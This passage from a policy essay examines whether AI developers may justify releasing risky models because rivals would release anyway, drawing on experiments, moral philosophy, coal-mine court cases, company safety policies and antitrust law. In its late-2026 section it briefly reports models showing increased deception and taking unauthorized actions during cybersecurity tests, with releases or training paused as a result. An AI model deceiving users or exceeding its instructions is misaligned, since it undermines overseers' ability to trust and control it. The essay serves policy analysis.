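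When people chose in turn, hardly anyone gave up the money once someone earlier had taken it. People in groups also learned from experience that one person giving up the money usually made no difference. When participants repeated the charity decision, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups that chose at the same time and by 14.2 points in groups that chose in turn, but barely changed among people deciding alone.

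These results show that people act on the excuse, but not that they exaggerate how likely others are to do the harm. In the mouse groups, participants underestimated that likelihood. The median participant put the chance that everyone else would refuse at about 10 percent, but given how often people actually agreed, it was about 0.2 percent. Falk and Szech also paid 87 uninvolved observers to predict the charity results accurately, and their estimates were very similar to those of the participants, who had a motive to excuse themselves.

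A newer experiment gives some support to the claim that people believe what is convenient. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,369 people in Germany to choose between a flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train with much lower emissions. Participants who chose the flight had a chance of receiving the money saved, while those who chose the train had a chance of having a donation made to cut emissions. One group read that someone else might take the seat on the plane if they did not. This raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points compared with a group that read nothing, and raised their estimate of how many others would fly by 3.7 points.

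Those people may simply have learned something from the statement. But another group read that the seat might stay empty, which should have lowered their estimate of how many others would fly. Their estimate instead rose by 6.0 points, and the share choosing the flight rose by 12.1 points. Danzer and Holzmann suggest that people may have adjusted their beliefs to make the choice more acceptable. The results are preliminary and the shifts in belief are small, though a shift of 5 points was enough to reverse the developer's decision above.

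### Whether a norm helps

People might resist the excuse "if I don't, someone else will" when they clearly regard the act as wrong. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir ran a series of experiments in which a participant could pass up a selfish gain, knowing that another might then take it. The 2017 working paper reports that people did not use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place. The published version (2023) is more cautious, reporting only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

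Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that a norm did little to prevent harmful trades. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. Of 1,022 participants, 841 said it was socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of donating €1.50. The share of traders who tried to make the trades that brought very little profit was 16 percent when each could trade only one unit, 32 percent when the limit was three units, and 83 percent when any trader could serve the whole market, so that no one could prevent a trade by abstaining.

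Traders in all three markets judged the trading about equally inappropriate, so the markets differed in how closely traders followed their own standards. Ziegler and colleagues also showed some traders results from an earlier session in which many people had traded, and others results from a session in which few had. Those who expected more trading from their competitors traded more themselves. This is good evidence that people trade more because they expect others to, rather than adopting that belief afterwards as an excuse.

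Of these markets, the unrestricted one most closely resembles the market for AI, particularly for open weights, because one published model can supply everyone who has the hardware. The norms for AI developers are also less settled. Most people would agree that cancelling a child's vaccine for €1 is wrong, but many developers sincerely believe that releasing a powerful model does more good than harm.

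These experiments can't show how much companies inflate q. Participants made anonymous choices over small sums, and most had no reputation to protect, no lawyers and no regulator. A company has far more money at stake, can hire forecasters and can discuss a release for months. Its employees may also all benefit from the same answer. Any of these differences could strengthen or weaken the effect.

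Researchers can mistake the cause of an effect even in a laboratory experiment. An earlier mouse experiment by Falk and Szech seemed to show that markets erode morals. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result but found that repeating the decision caused it, rather than trading in a market. The safest conclusion for AI is that people can act differently when they believe they are replaceable, so it matters who forms that belief and how.

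### If the replacement really would happen

About 18 percent of the people in the mouse experiment who were certain their choice made no difference still refused the money. Philosophers disagree about whether such a refusal makes sense.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a young family who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the job will otherwise go to another chemist, who has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

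A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would tell George to take the job because the research would then go more slowly. Williams objected that this view holds George responsible for what the other chemist would do, and requires him to set aside the convictions he has built his life around. The objection applies less well to a company than to a person, though it may apply to an engineer whom the company asks to work on the release. George's case also differs from a developer's because Williams stipulates that the replacement is certain and worse, while a developer has to estimate how likely a replacement is and whether it would be worse.

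Jonathan Glover examined the excuse from a viewpoint closer to utilitarianism in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. At first, each bandit steals one bowl. On a later raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even when nobody can perceive that share. The same reasoning applies to a series of AI releases that each add a little risk.

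Glover treated "someone else will do it" as a separate argument because, in such cases, the total harm may be the same whatever one person does. The argument has more force for somebody who cares only about consequences. But refusing can have side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse, and these have to be counted too. For a developer, the side effects are how rivals react to its decision.

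Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses harms that several people produce together. In one example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong just because neither made the victim worse off than the other's shot alone would have. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who perform those acts must be the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

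On this view, two developers that knowingly release equally dangerous models on the same day can both act wrongly, like the owners of the five asbestos mines. This doesn't raise the value of waiting alone, but it gives both developers a reason to seek an agreement to wait. It also explains why "our rival would have done it" sounds weak when the rival can say the same. Falk and colleagues recount a similar case, that of Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison after helping to hide the company's losses. Fastow thought Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but said that this did not excuse what he did.

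### Blocked coal and other coal

Courts have had to decide how much proof to require when a company claims that others would supply a product if it did not. Mining companies often use what critics call the drug dealer's defence, arguing that blocking a coal mine would not reduce emissions because buyers would burn coal from somewhere else.

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*, Australia's NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) refused permission for the Rocky Hill mine, which would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years, including coking coal for making steel. The company's expert suggested that if Australian mines did not meet the demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. The judge, Brian Preston, found no evidence that this would happen. He said those countries might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines. The company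 had also not shown that supply, demand and price would allow other coal to replace Rocky Hill's.

Preston added that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project elsewhere might cause the same harm. This is close to Parfit's position, and the argument would hold even if the company had proved its forecast. However, the main reasons for the refusal were the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community, and emissions were only an additional reason.

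The judgment relied on an American case from 2017, *WildEarth Guardians v US Bureau of Land Management*. The bureau had approved coal leases on the assumption that other mines would replace every tonne if it refused. The appeal court found no support for this assumption in the bureau's records and called it irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

Blocking a mine makes coal slightly more expensive, so other mines produce more and buyers use less. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in price leads other mines to produce 0.8 percent more and buyers to use 0.2 percent less. Other mines then replace about 80 percent of the blocked coal, and the remaining 20 percent is never burned. For a mine the size of Rocky Hill, that 20 percent is about 4 million tonnes. A second AI model can similarly increase total use by making the capability cheaper, so h would be above zero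 even if the two models were identical.

But Preston's reasoning is inconsistent. The company also argued that the world needed the mine's coal for steel, and Preston answered that other Australian mines, existing or already approved, could meet the demand. If so, steelmakers would burn much of that amount of coal anyway, and refusing the mine would prevent less pollution than its total emissions suggest. Preston discounts the mine's benefit because of substitutes but hardly discounts its harm, which is the reverse of the developer's one-sided calculation.

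Environmental Law Australia lists eight earlier Australian cases or groups of cases in which a government or court accepted the mining companies' claim. In one, a lower court found that the Alpha mine in Queensland would not increase global emissions, because without it Asian power stations would buy coal elsewhere. The state's Court of Appeal dismissed a challenge to that decision in 2016, according to The Guardian's *Climate change challenge to Gina Rinehart’s Alpha mine dismissed by court* (2016). The court accepted that emissions from burning exported coal could count against a mine if somebody showed that they would add to the global total.

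The Climate Litigation Database's *Coast and Country Association of Queensland Inc. v. Smith* explains that the Court of Appeal based its conclusion on the lower courts' responsibility for deciding factual questions, such as the nature of the coal market. The ruling therefore did not establish that coal is always replaceable. Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

In 2024, an English judge rejected a developer's claim that every tonne from a coking-coal mine at Whitehaven would replace a tonne of American coal. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the judge held that the mine would add another source to the world market and that American producers would sell their coal elsewhere. Landmark Chambers, a barristers' chambers, reports that the court also found the minister's treatment of the claim inconsistent and irrational.

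The outcomes depended partly on which side had the burden of proof. At Rocky Hill, the company had to show that a replacement would appear, and failed. In the Alpha appeal, the objectors had to challenge a finding that one would. An AI developer deciding on its own release has no judge or opponent to demand evidence, so it can assume perfect substitution without proving it.

### When a convenient estimate is right

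A developer may have a motive to exaggerate q even when q is high, so critics are wrong to reject a forecast just because it suits the forecaster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within a month of Anthropic restricting Mythos Preview, and a developer that had forecast this would have been right, whatever it stood to gain.

A developer's motive to overstate the chance of a rival's release affects how much outsiders should learn from its forecast. Suppose half of all developers that consider waiting have a close rival. A careful developer reports a close rival 90 percent of the time when it has one and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't, so its report should raise an outsider's estimate from 50 to 82 percent. A biased developer reports one 95 percent of the time when it has a close rival and 80 percent of the time when it doesn't, so its report should raise the estimate only to 54 percent. The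 outsider should mostly ignore the biased report, but should not treat it as evidence that the developer has no close rival.

A statement against the developer's interest, such as the forecast OpenAI published about delaying GPT-4, is more informative than one that serves it. For example, if the biased developer reports that no rival is close, the chance that one is close falls to 20 percent.

### Checks on the estimate

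The most direct way for a developer to check whether it overstates the chance of a rival release is to record its forecasts before each decision and score them later. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a release counts as 1 and no release as 0, so lower scores are better. If a developer forecasts 0.8 on ten occasions and a rival releases on four of them, its average score is 0.40. Forecasting 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

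Scoring takes time to expose a moderate bias. Suppose a developer always puts q at 0.8 when it is really 0.6. Over ten forecasts, a rival would release about six times, but a forecaster who was right to say 0.8 would still see six or fewer releases about 12 percent of the time. Over 40 forecasts, a rival would release about 24 times, and a forecaster who was right to say 0.8 would see that few less than 1 percent of the time, if the cases were independent. No single developer makes 40 such decisions in a year, so several would have to pool their records.

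Forecasts also need definite terms. Anthropic's prediction that many companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months can be scored only after somebody decides how many companies count as "many" and which test a model must pass. Outsiders could check more if developers forecast both when a named rival will finish a comparable model and when it will release one.

Outside forecasters can help because they don't lose sales if the estimated chance is low. Falk and Szech's observers are a small example, since they read the same instructions as the participants and earned money only for accuracy. A developer could give several forecasters the same evidence and pay them according to their accuracy. It should not choose whose forecasts to use after seeing them. Outsiders will know less about the developer's model, and perhaps less about its rivals, so the developer should also give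 its own estimate and explain any large difference from theirs.

A developer could let others repeat its calculation by publishing its figures for q, h and b, the test that a substitute must pass, and the value of q at which it would change its mind. In the first example above, that value is 0.62, so a reader who learned that the developer's estimate was 0.65 would know that a slightly lower estimate would have changed the decision. If publishing a forecast might provoke rivals, the developer could deposit it with an auditor and publish it afterwards.

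Outsiders can compare a developer's estimate of the chance that someone else will release with what it tells other people. A developer that promises investors a one-year lead contradicts itself if it tells a regulator that a rival will match its model within a month, unless it explains why the two claims concern different capabilities.

### Overrating one's own uniqueness

Developers can also understate the chance that someone else will release. Participants in the mouse experiment greatly overestimated how likely they were to be decisive, and a company that has spent years building a model may likewise underestimate how close others are. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can also bring publicity, because it suggests to customers and investors that the model is powerful. Some critics accused OpenAI of seeking attention in this way when it withheld GPT-2.

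Underestimating the chance that someone else will release makes a delay look more useful than it is. Take the test that catches 70 percent of dangerous models and costs 1 to run. If a developer thinks a rival with a perfect substitute has a 30 percent chance of releasing, waiting for the test seems to be worth 1.7. If the chance is really 80 percent, waiting loses 0.2. The loss is larger if defenders go without a useful tool while attackers already have a substitute.

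A developer may overstate or understate the chance that someone else will release, depending on what it has decided to do. A company gains by presenting its model as unique when it announces a restricted release, and by presenting its next model as replaceable when it wants to release that one. Keeping forecasts for both kinds of decision in a single record would make such a switch visible.

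## How company policies and agreements treat a competitor's release

A developer can limit its own room for self-serving estimates by deciding in advance what it will do when a rival catches up. Several AI companies have such rules in their safety policies. Some rules apply only after a rival has released a dangerous model, while others apply as soon as the company expects such a release. The rules also differ in what the company must show and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

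### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had one like it. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with levels of safeguards. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, this system "implicitly requires" Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models become too capable for the safeguards it can provide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

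Anthropic's commitment always had an exception for competitors, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help with the defence. From October 2024 it could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

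An ordinary commercial rival would rarely have met the 2023 test. Under the 2024 wording, a forecast about such a rival could be enough to meet it. The clause concerned safeguards rather than release dates, but a company can release a model sooner by lowering the safeguards the model needs.

In the running example, a rival has an 80 percent chance of releasing a perfect substitute. If the company uses an exception based on that forecast and skips the test, the public loses the 1.6 that waiting is worth. The whole loss comes from the 20 percent chance that the rival never releases, so the company would avoid it by using the exception only after the rival had released.

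Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and more powerful models were available by the time slower studies of biological risk were finished. Second, governments had acted slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. A report by the research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

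Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competitors, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic accepted that careless developers were not yet setting the pace, so it was changing the rule because of what it expected rivals to do.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

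| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
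| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, the case that developers usually cite as a reason not to wait. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although its policy has stated since April 2026 that it may pause even where it has not promised to. If the competitor has an 80 percent chance of releasing, and the developer's own release would still add half of the harm and half of the benefit, waiting is worth 4.8 to the public, but nothing in the appendix would require the developer to wait.

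Uncertainty about rivals also counts against delay. If "clear evidence" means that the chance of a rival release is below 10 percent, the first commitment would lapse at 11 percent, even though waiting would still be worth 7.1 out of a possible 8. The first commitment may seldom apply anyway, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second commitment requires evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four, and Anthropic has a 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it has a 24 percent chance of getting it about all of them.

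"Highly capable" here covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its skill at writing exploits, although the first two commitments would not have required it to.

Anthropic itself decides when a model crosses the threshold, and the decision is hard. On 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company had written in a document one day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The first commitment also covers models that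 Anthropic will "imminently develop", so an expectation may be enough to trigger it.

METR, an independent evaluator, has checked part of this judgment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

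A separate procedure applies if Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small. It must then publish

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- the benefits of continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide.

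Readers would learn a good deal from these disclosures about h, the share of harm that Anthropic's release still adds, and something about the benefits. The company need not disclose q, the chance that a rival releases during a delay, or estimate its own effect on rivals. It defines marginal risk analysis by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which takes the rivals' behaviour as given. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that a company in the lead "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's releases hasten its rivals' releases, it partly causes some of the risk it treats as unavoidable.

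Outside review may also come too late to affect a release. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board decides, and may later require this.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics had accused Anthropic of breaking its commitments even before 2026. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without meeting a requirement it had set for itself in 2023. Anthropic had changed the requirement before the release. A marked-up copy of the policy showed the change, but the page listing the policy's versions did not highlight it.

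The dispute over version 3.0 is about how people understood the promise. Anthropic could point to the exception for competitors, which made the whole commitment conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. One reader of Karnofsky's explanation of the change recalled that, in conversations over several years, no Anthropic employee had said the policy would hold only if every other company adopted something similar.

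Anthropic also did not use the exception, which would have required it to identify a rival that was passing a threshold without equivalent protection. Instead, it rewrote the policy, which it could do without identifying such a rival.

A company that can rewrite its own promise will keep it only while breaking it would do the company more harm than keeping it. For the developer that loses 5 when a rival releases first, waiting is worth −2.4 if the chance of that is 80 percent. A public promise to wait changes this developer's decision only if it would lose more than 2.4 by breaking the promise, for example because employees would leave or regulators would step in. Once the company has withdrawn the promise, that potential loss no longer deters it from releasing.

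Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and rely on the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last because they doubted that the company would ever have paused, and thought it better to admit this than to keep a commitment nobody would follow. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

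This defence is convincing for safeguards that nobody can yet build. No penalty could make Anthropic meet an impossible security standard, and a company facing an indefinite pause has a strong motive to decide that its model has not crossed the threshold. The defence is weaker for safeguards that are possible but expensive, because a promise with a penalty for breaking it could make a company pay for them. Williams and Freund themselves think Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

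The change could also affect other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's. If they all copied the old rule, each would start with strong safeguards and keep them until a rival failed to. Under the new rule, each would start with weaker safeguards and strengthen them only after the others had, so they might all wait for one another.

Amodei replies that Anthropic influences rivals by example. When recruits choose the company because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the company in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that a company leading in this way also draws others into the race for capability. Mowshowitz considers the "top" far too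 low to justify drawing them in, and says Anthropic's record is mixed because it sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI added its own competitor clause in an April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

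The clause depends on something a rival has already done, so it avoids the main fault of Anthropic's 2024 wording. It also partly accounts for how rivals react. If every company stayed a little safer than its least careful competitor, safeguards could still decline, but no company could justify going below the lowest level already reached.

A release can still increase total harm when the developer's model is safer than the rival's. Suppose, as before, that the rival's model does 2 units of harm per user and that 60 percent of the developer's users would otherwise have used it. If the developer's model does 1.9 units per user, releasing it increases total harm by 0.7 units per user. To avoid any increase, the model would have to do no more than 1.2 units per user.

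The condition on overall risk is therefore the one that protects the public and the hardest to check. GovAI's doubts about whether companies can judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards apply to this condition. OpenAI makes the judgment itself, though a public announcement would at least let others dispute it.

| Rule | Actual or expected rival | What the company must show | Effect on rivals |
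|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Expected, but only in an extreme emergency | Recklessness that threatens an imminent catastrophe | Not considered |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Either | That the rival lacks equivalent safeguards | Addressed only by pressing for regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026, when it relies on marginal risk | Either | How its models and safeguards compare, and the benefits of continuing | Its efforts to encourage regulation, but not whether it speeds rivals up |
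| OpenAI, 2025 | Actual | No meaningful increase in overall risk | Safeguards must stay stricter than the rival's |

OpenAI has since revised its safety procedures. Under the system it described in November 2026, staff must argue from evidence that a model is safe, with reviews before the model moves from research to employee use and again before release. These reviews would be a natural place to test a claim about a rival, because reviewers could ask for evidence before the company acts on the claim.

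Other companies' policies are looser on this point. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, so the rule depends on general industry practice rather than on any particular release. Meta's framework of the same year bases its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's release can take a model below the threshold even if the model hasn't changed. Microsoft's framework takes into account how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. Meta's and Microsoft's comparisons concern only h.

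The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to find a model's systemic risks acceptable before they release it. They may do less testing if they can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already met the required standard. They must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison. A rival's dangerous model therefore can't serve as the reference, and a company will rarely know enough about a rival's closed model to use it even if it is safe.

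### What the companies did in late 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back, a stricter decision than its competitor clause might suggest. Besides the unauthorised behaviour, the model showed more deception, according to a Reuters account of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI did not cite its rivals as a reason to release the model anyway. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

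The episode shows that a leading company will give up a launch date while a close rival is active. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if the harm fell mostly on outsiders. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so commercial and public interests both favored delay. The decision to delay would be harder if a model worked well for customers and equally well for criminals.

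Anthropic went beyond its written commitments in the same period. To improve security and alignment, it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

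Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Suppose a rival takes three months on average to reach the same capability, at a constant rate. By the formula for average postponement, a six-week delay then postpones the capability by about five weeks, so most of a short delay remains even with a close competitor.

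*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence that the pause did not hurt the company, since buyers may have been reacting to something else or may have read the announcement as a sign of a powerful model. A developer's decision depends heavily on its private loss from being second. In the running example, with an 80 percent chance of a rival release, the developer releases if that loss is 5 and waits if it is less than 2.

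Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped parts of its work after incidents during cybersecurity tests, then resumed most of it under new safeguards. In one incident, an outside testing environment had mistakenly allowed internet access.

### Waiting together

Companies can also try to lower q. Suppose a developer runs a three-month test, and each of its three rivals has an independent 40 percent chance of releasing a perfect substitute during that time.

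| Arrangement | Chance that at least one rival releases | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 78% | 1.7 |
| Two rivals agree to wait, but each has a 10% chance of releasing anyway | 51% | 3.9 |
| Two rivals agree to wait and keep their word | 40% | 4.8 |
| All three agree, but each has a 10% chance of releasing anyway | 27% | 5.8 |

An agreement can more than double the value of waiting even if it leaves out one rival or companies sometimes break it. Critics who call joint restraint pointless because some company will always stay out set too high a standard, at least for delays of a few months.

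According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who leads. In its view, a credible slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

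By November OpenAI was proposing limits that laboratories could adopt themselves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each laboratory adopt "common limits" on its models and cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, supported limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would have to put safeguards in place before each step up.

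Tying each limit to a milestone, as Commey recommends for defender-first releases, guards against a joint delay in which nobody tests or repairs anything.

Pachocki proposes perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 2.08 for a perplexity of 8 and 1.95 for a perplexity of 7. Lower loss means better prediction. Companies would have to test their models on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

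In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a limit on it could take effect well before a release. But Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems.

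Kaplan's objections are serious for a developer worried about one dangerous skill. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they write exploits if one company spent far more on the later stage. A limit on loss might then appear to slow everyone down but leave q unchanged for that skill. A limit based on several measures, including tests of the finished model, would be harder to evade but would take longer to agree on.

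Publishing the figures is useful even without an agreed limit, because a developer that can see a rival's loss over time can base its forecast on more than rumour. Independent evaluators inside several companies could also confirm to each company that the others were waiting, without passing on technical secrets. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

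Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to improve its successors. A rival can copy this rule without negotiating, but two weeks is too short to change q much.

### The antitrust obstacle

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

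The concern behind antitrust law is reasonable, because competitors that agree to delay products can keep prices high and avoid expenses, and they could use safety as a convincing pretext. American courts have also been reluctant to accept public safety as a justification for restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

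US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade but allows companies to make similar decisions independently. This is a reason to prefer limits that each laboratory adopts by itself, as Pachocki proposed. If the companies are in a Stag Hunt, publishing these limits may be enough, because it makes each company more confident that the others will wait. If they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, restraint has to be enforceable, and an enforceable private agreement is the most at risk of breaking antitrust law.

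Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could state, for example, that companies may share test results and safety methods but not launch dates or prices. That would help developers estimate h, but it would help less with q, because developers deciding whether to wait most want to know their rivals' launch dates.

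Legislation would avoid the need for an agreement. Amodei has called for a law that blocks the training or deployment of models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a law would bind every company within its jurisdiction, including those that refuse to sign an agreement. If two of the three rivals in the example are American and the third is Chinese, a US law that stopped the two American companies would cut the chance of a rival release from 78 to 40 percent. Lowering it further would require either the coordination with China that Amodei also proposes or a Chinese developer with its own reasons to wait.
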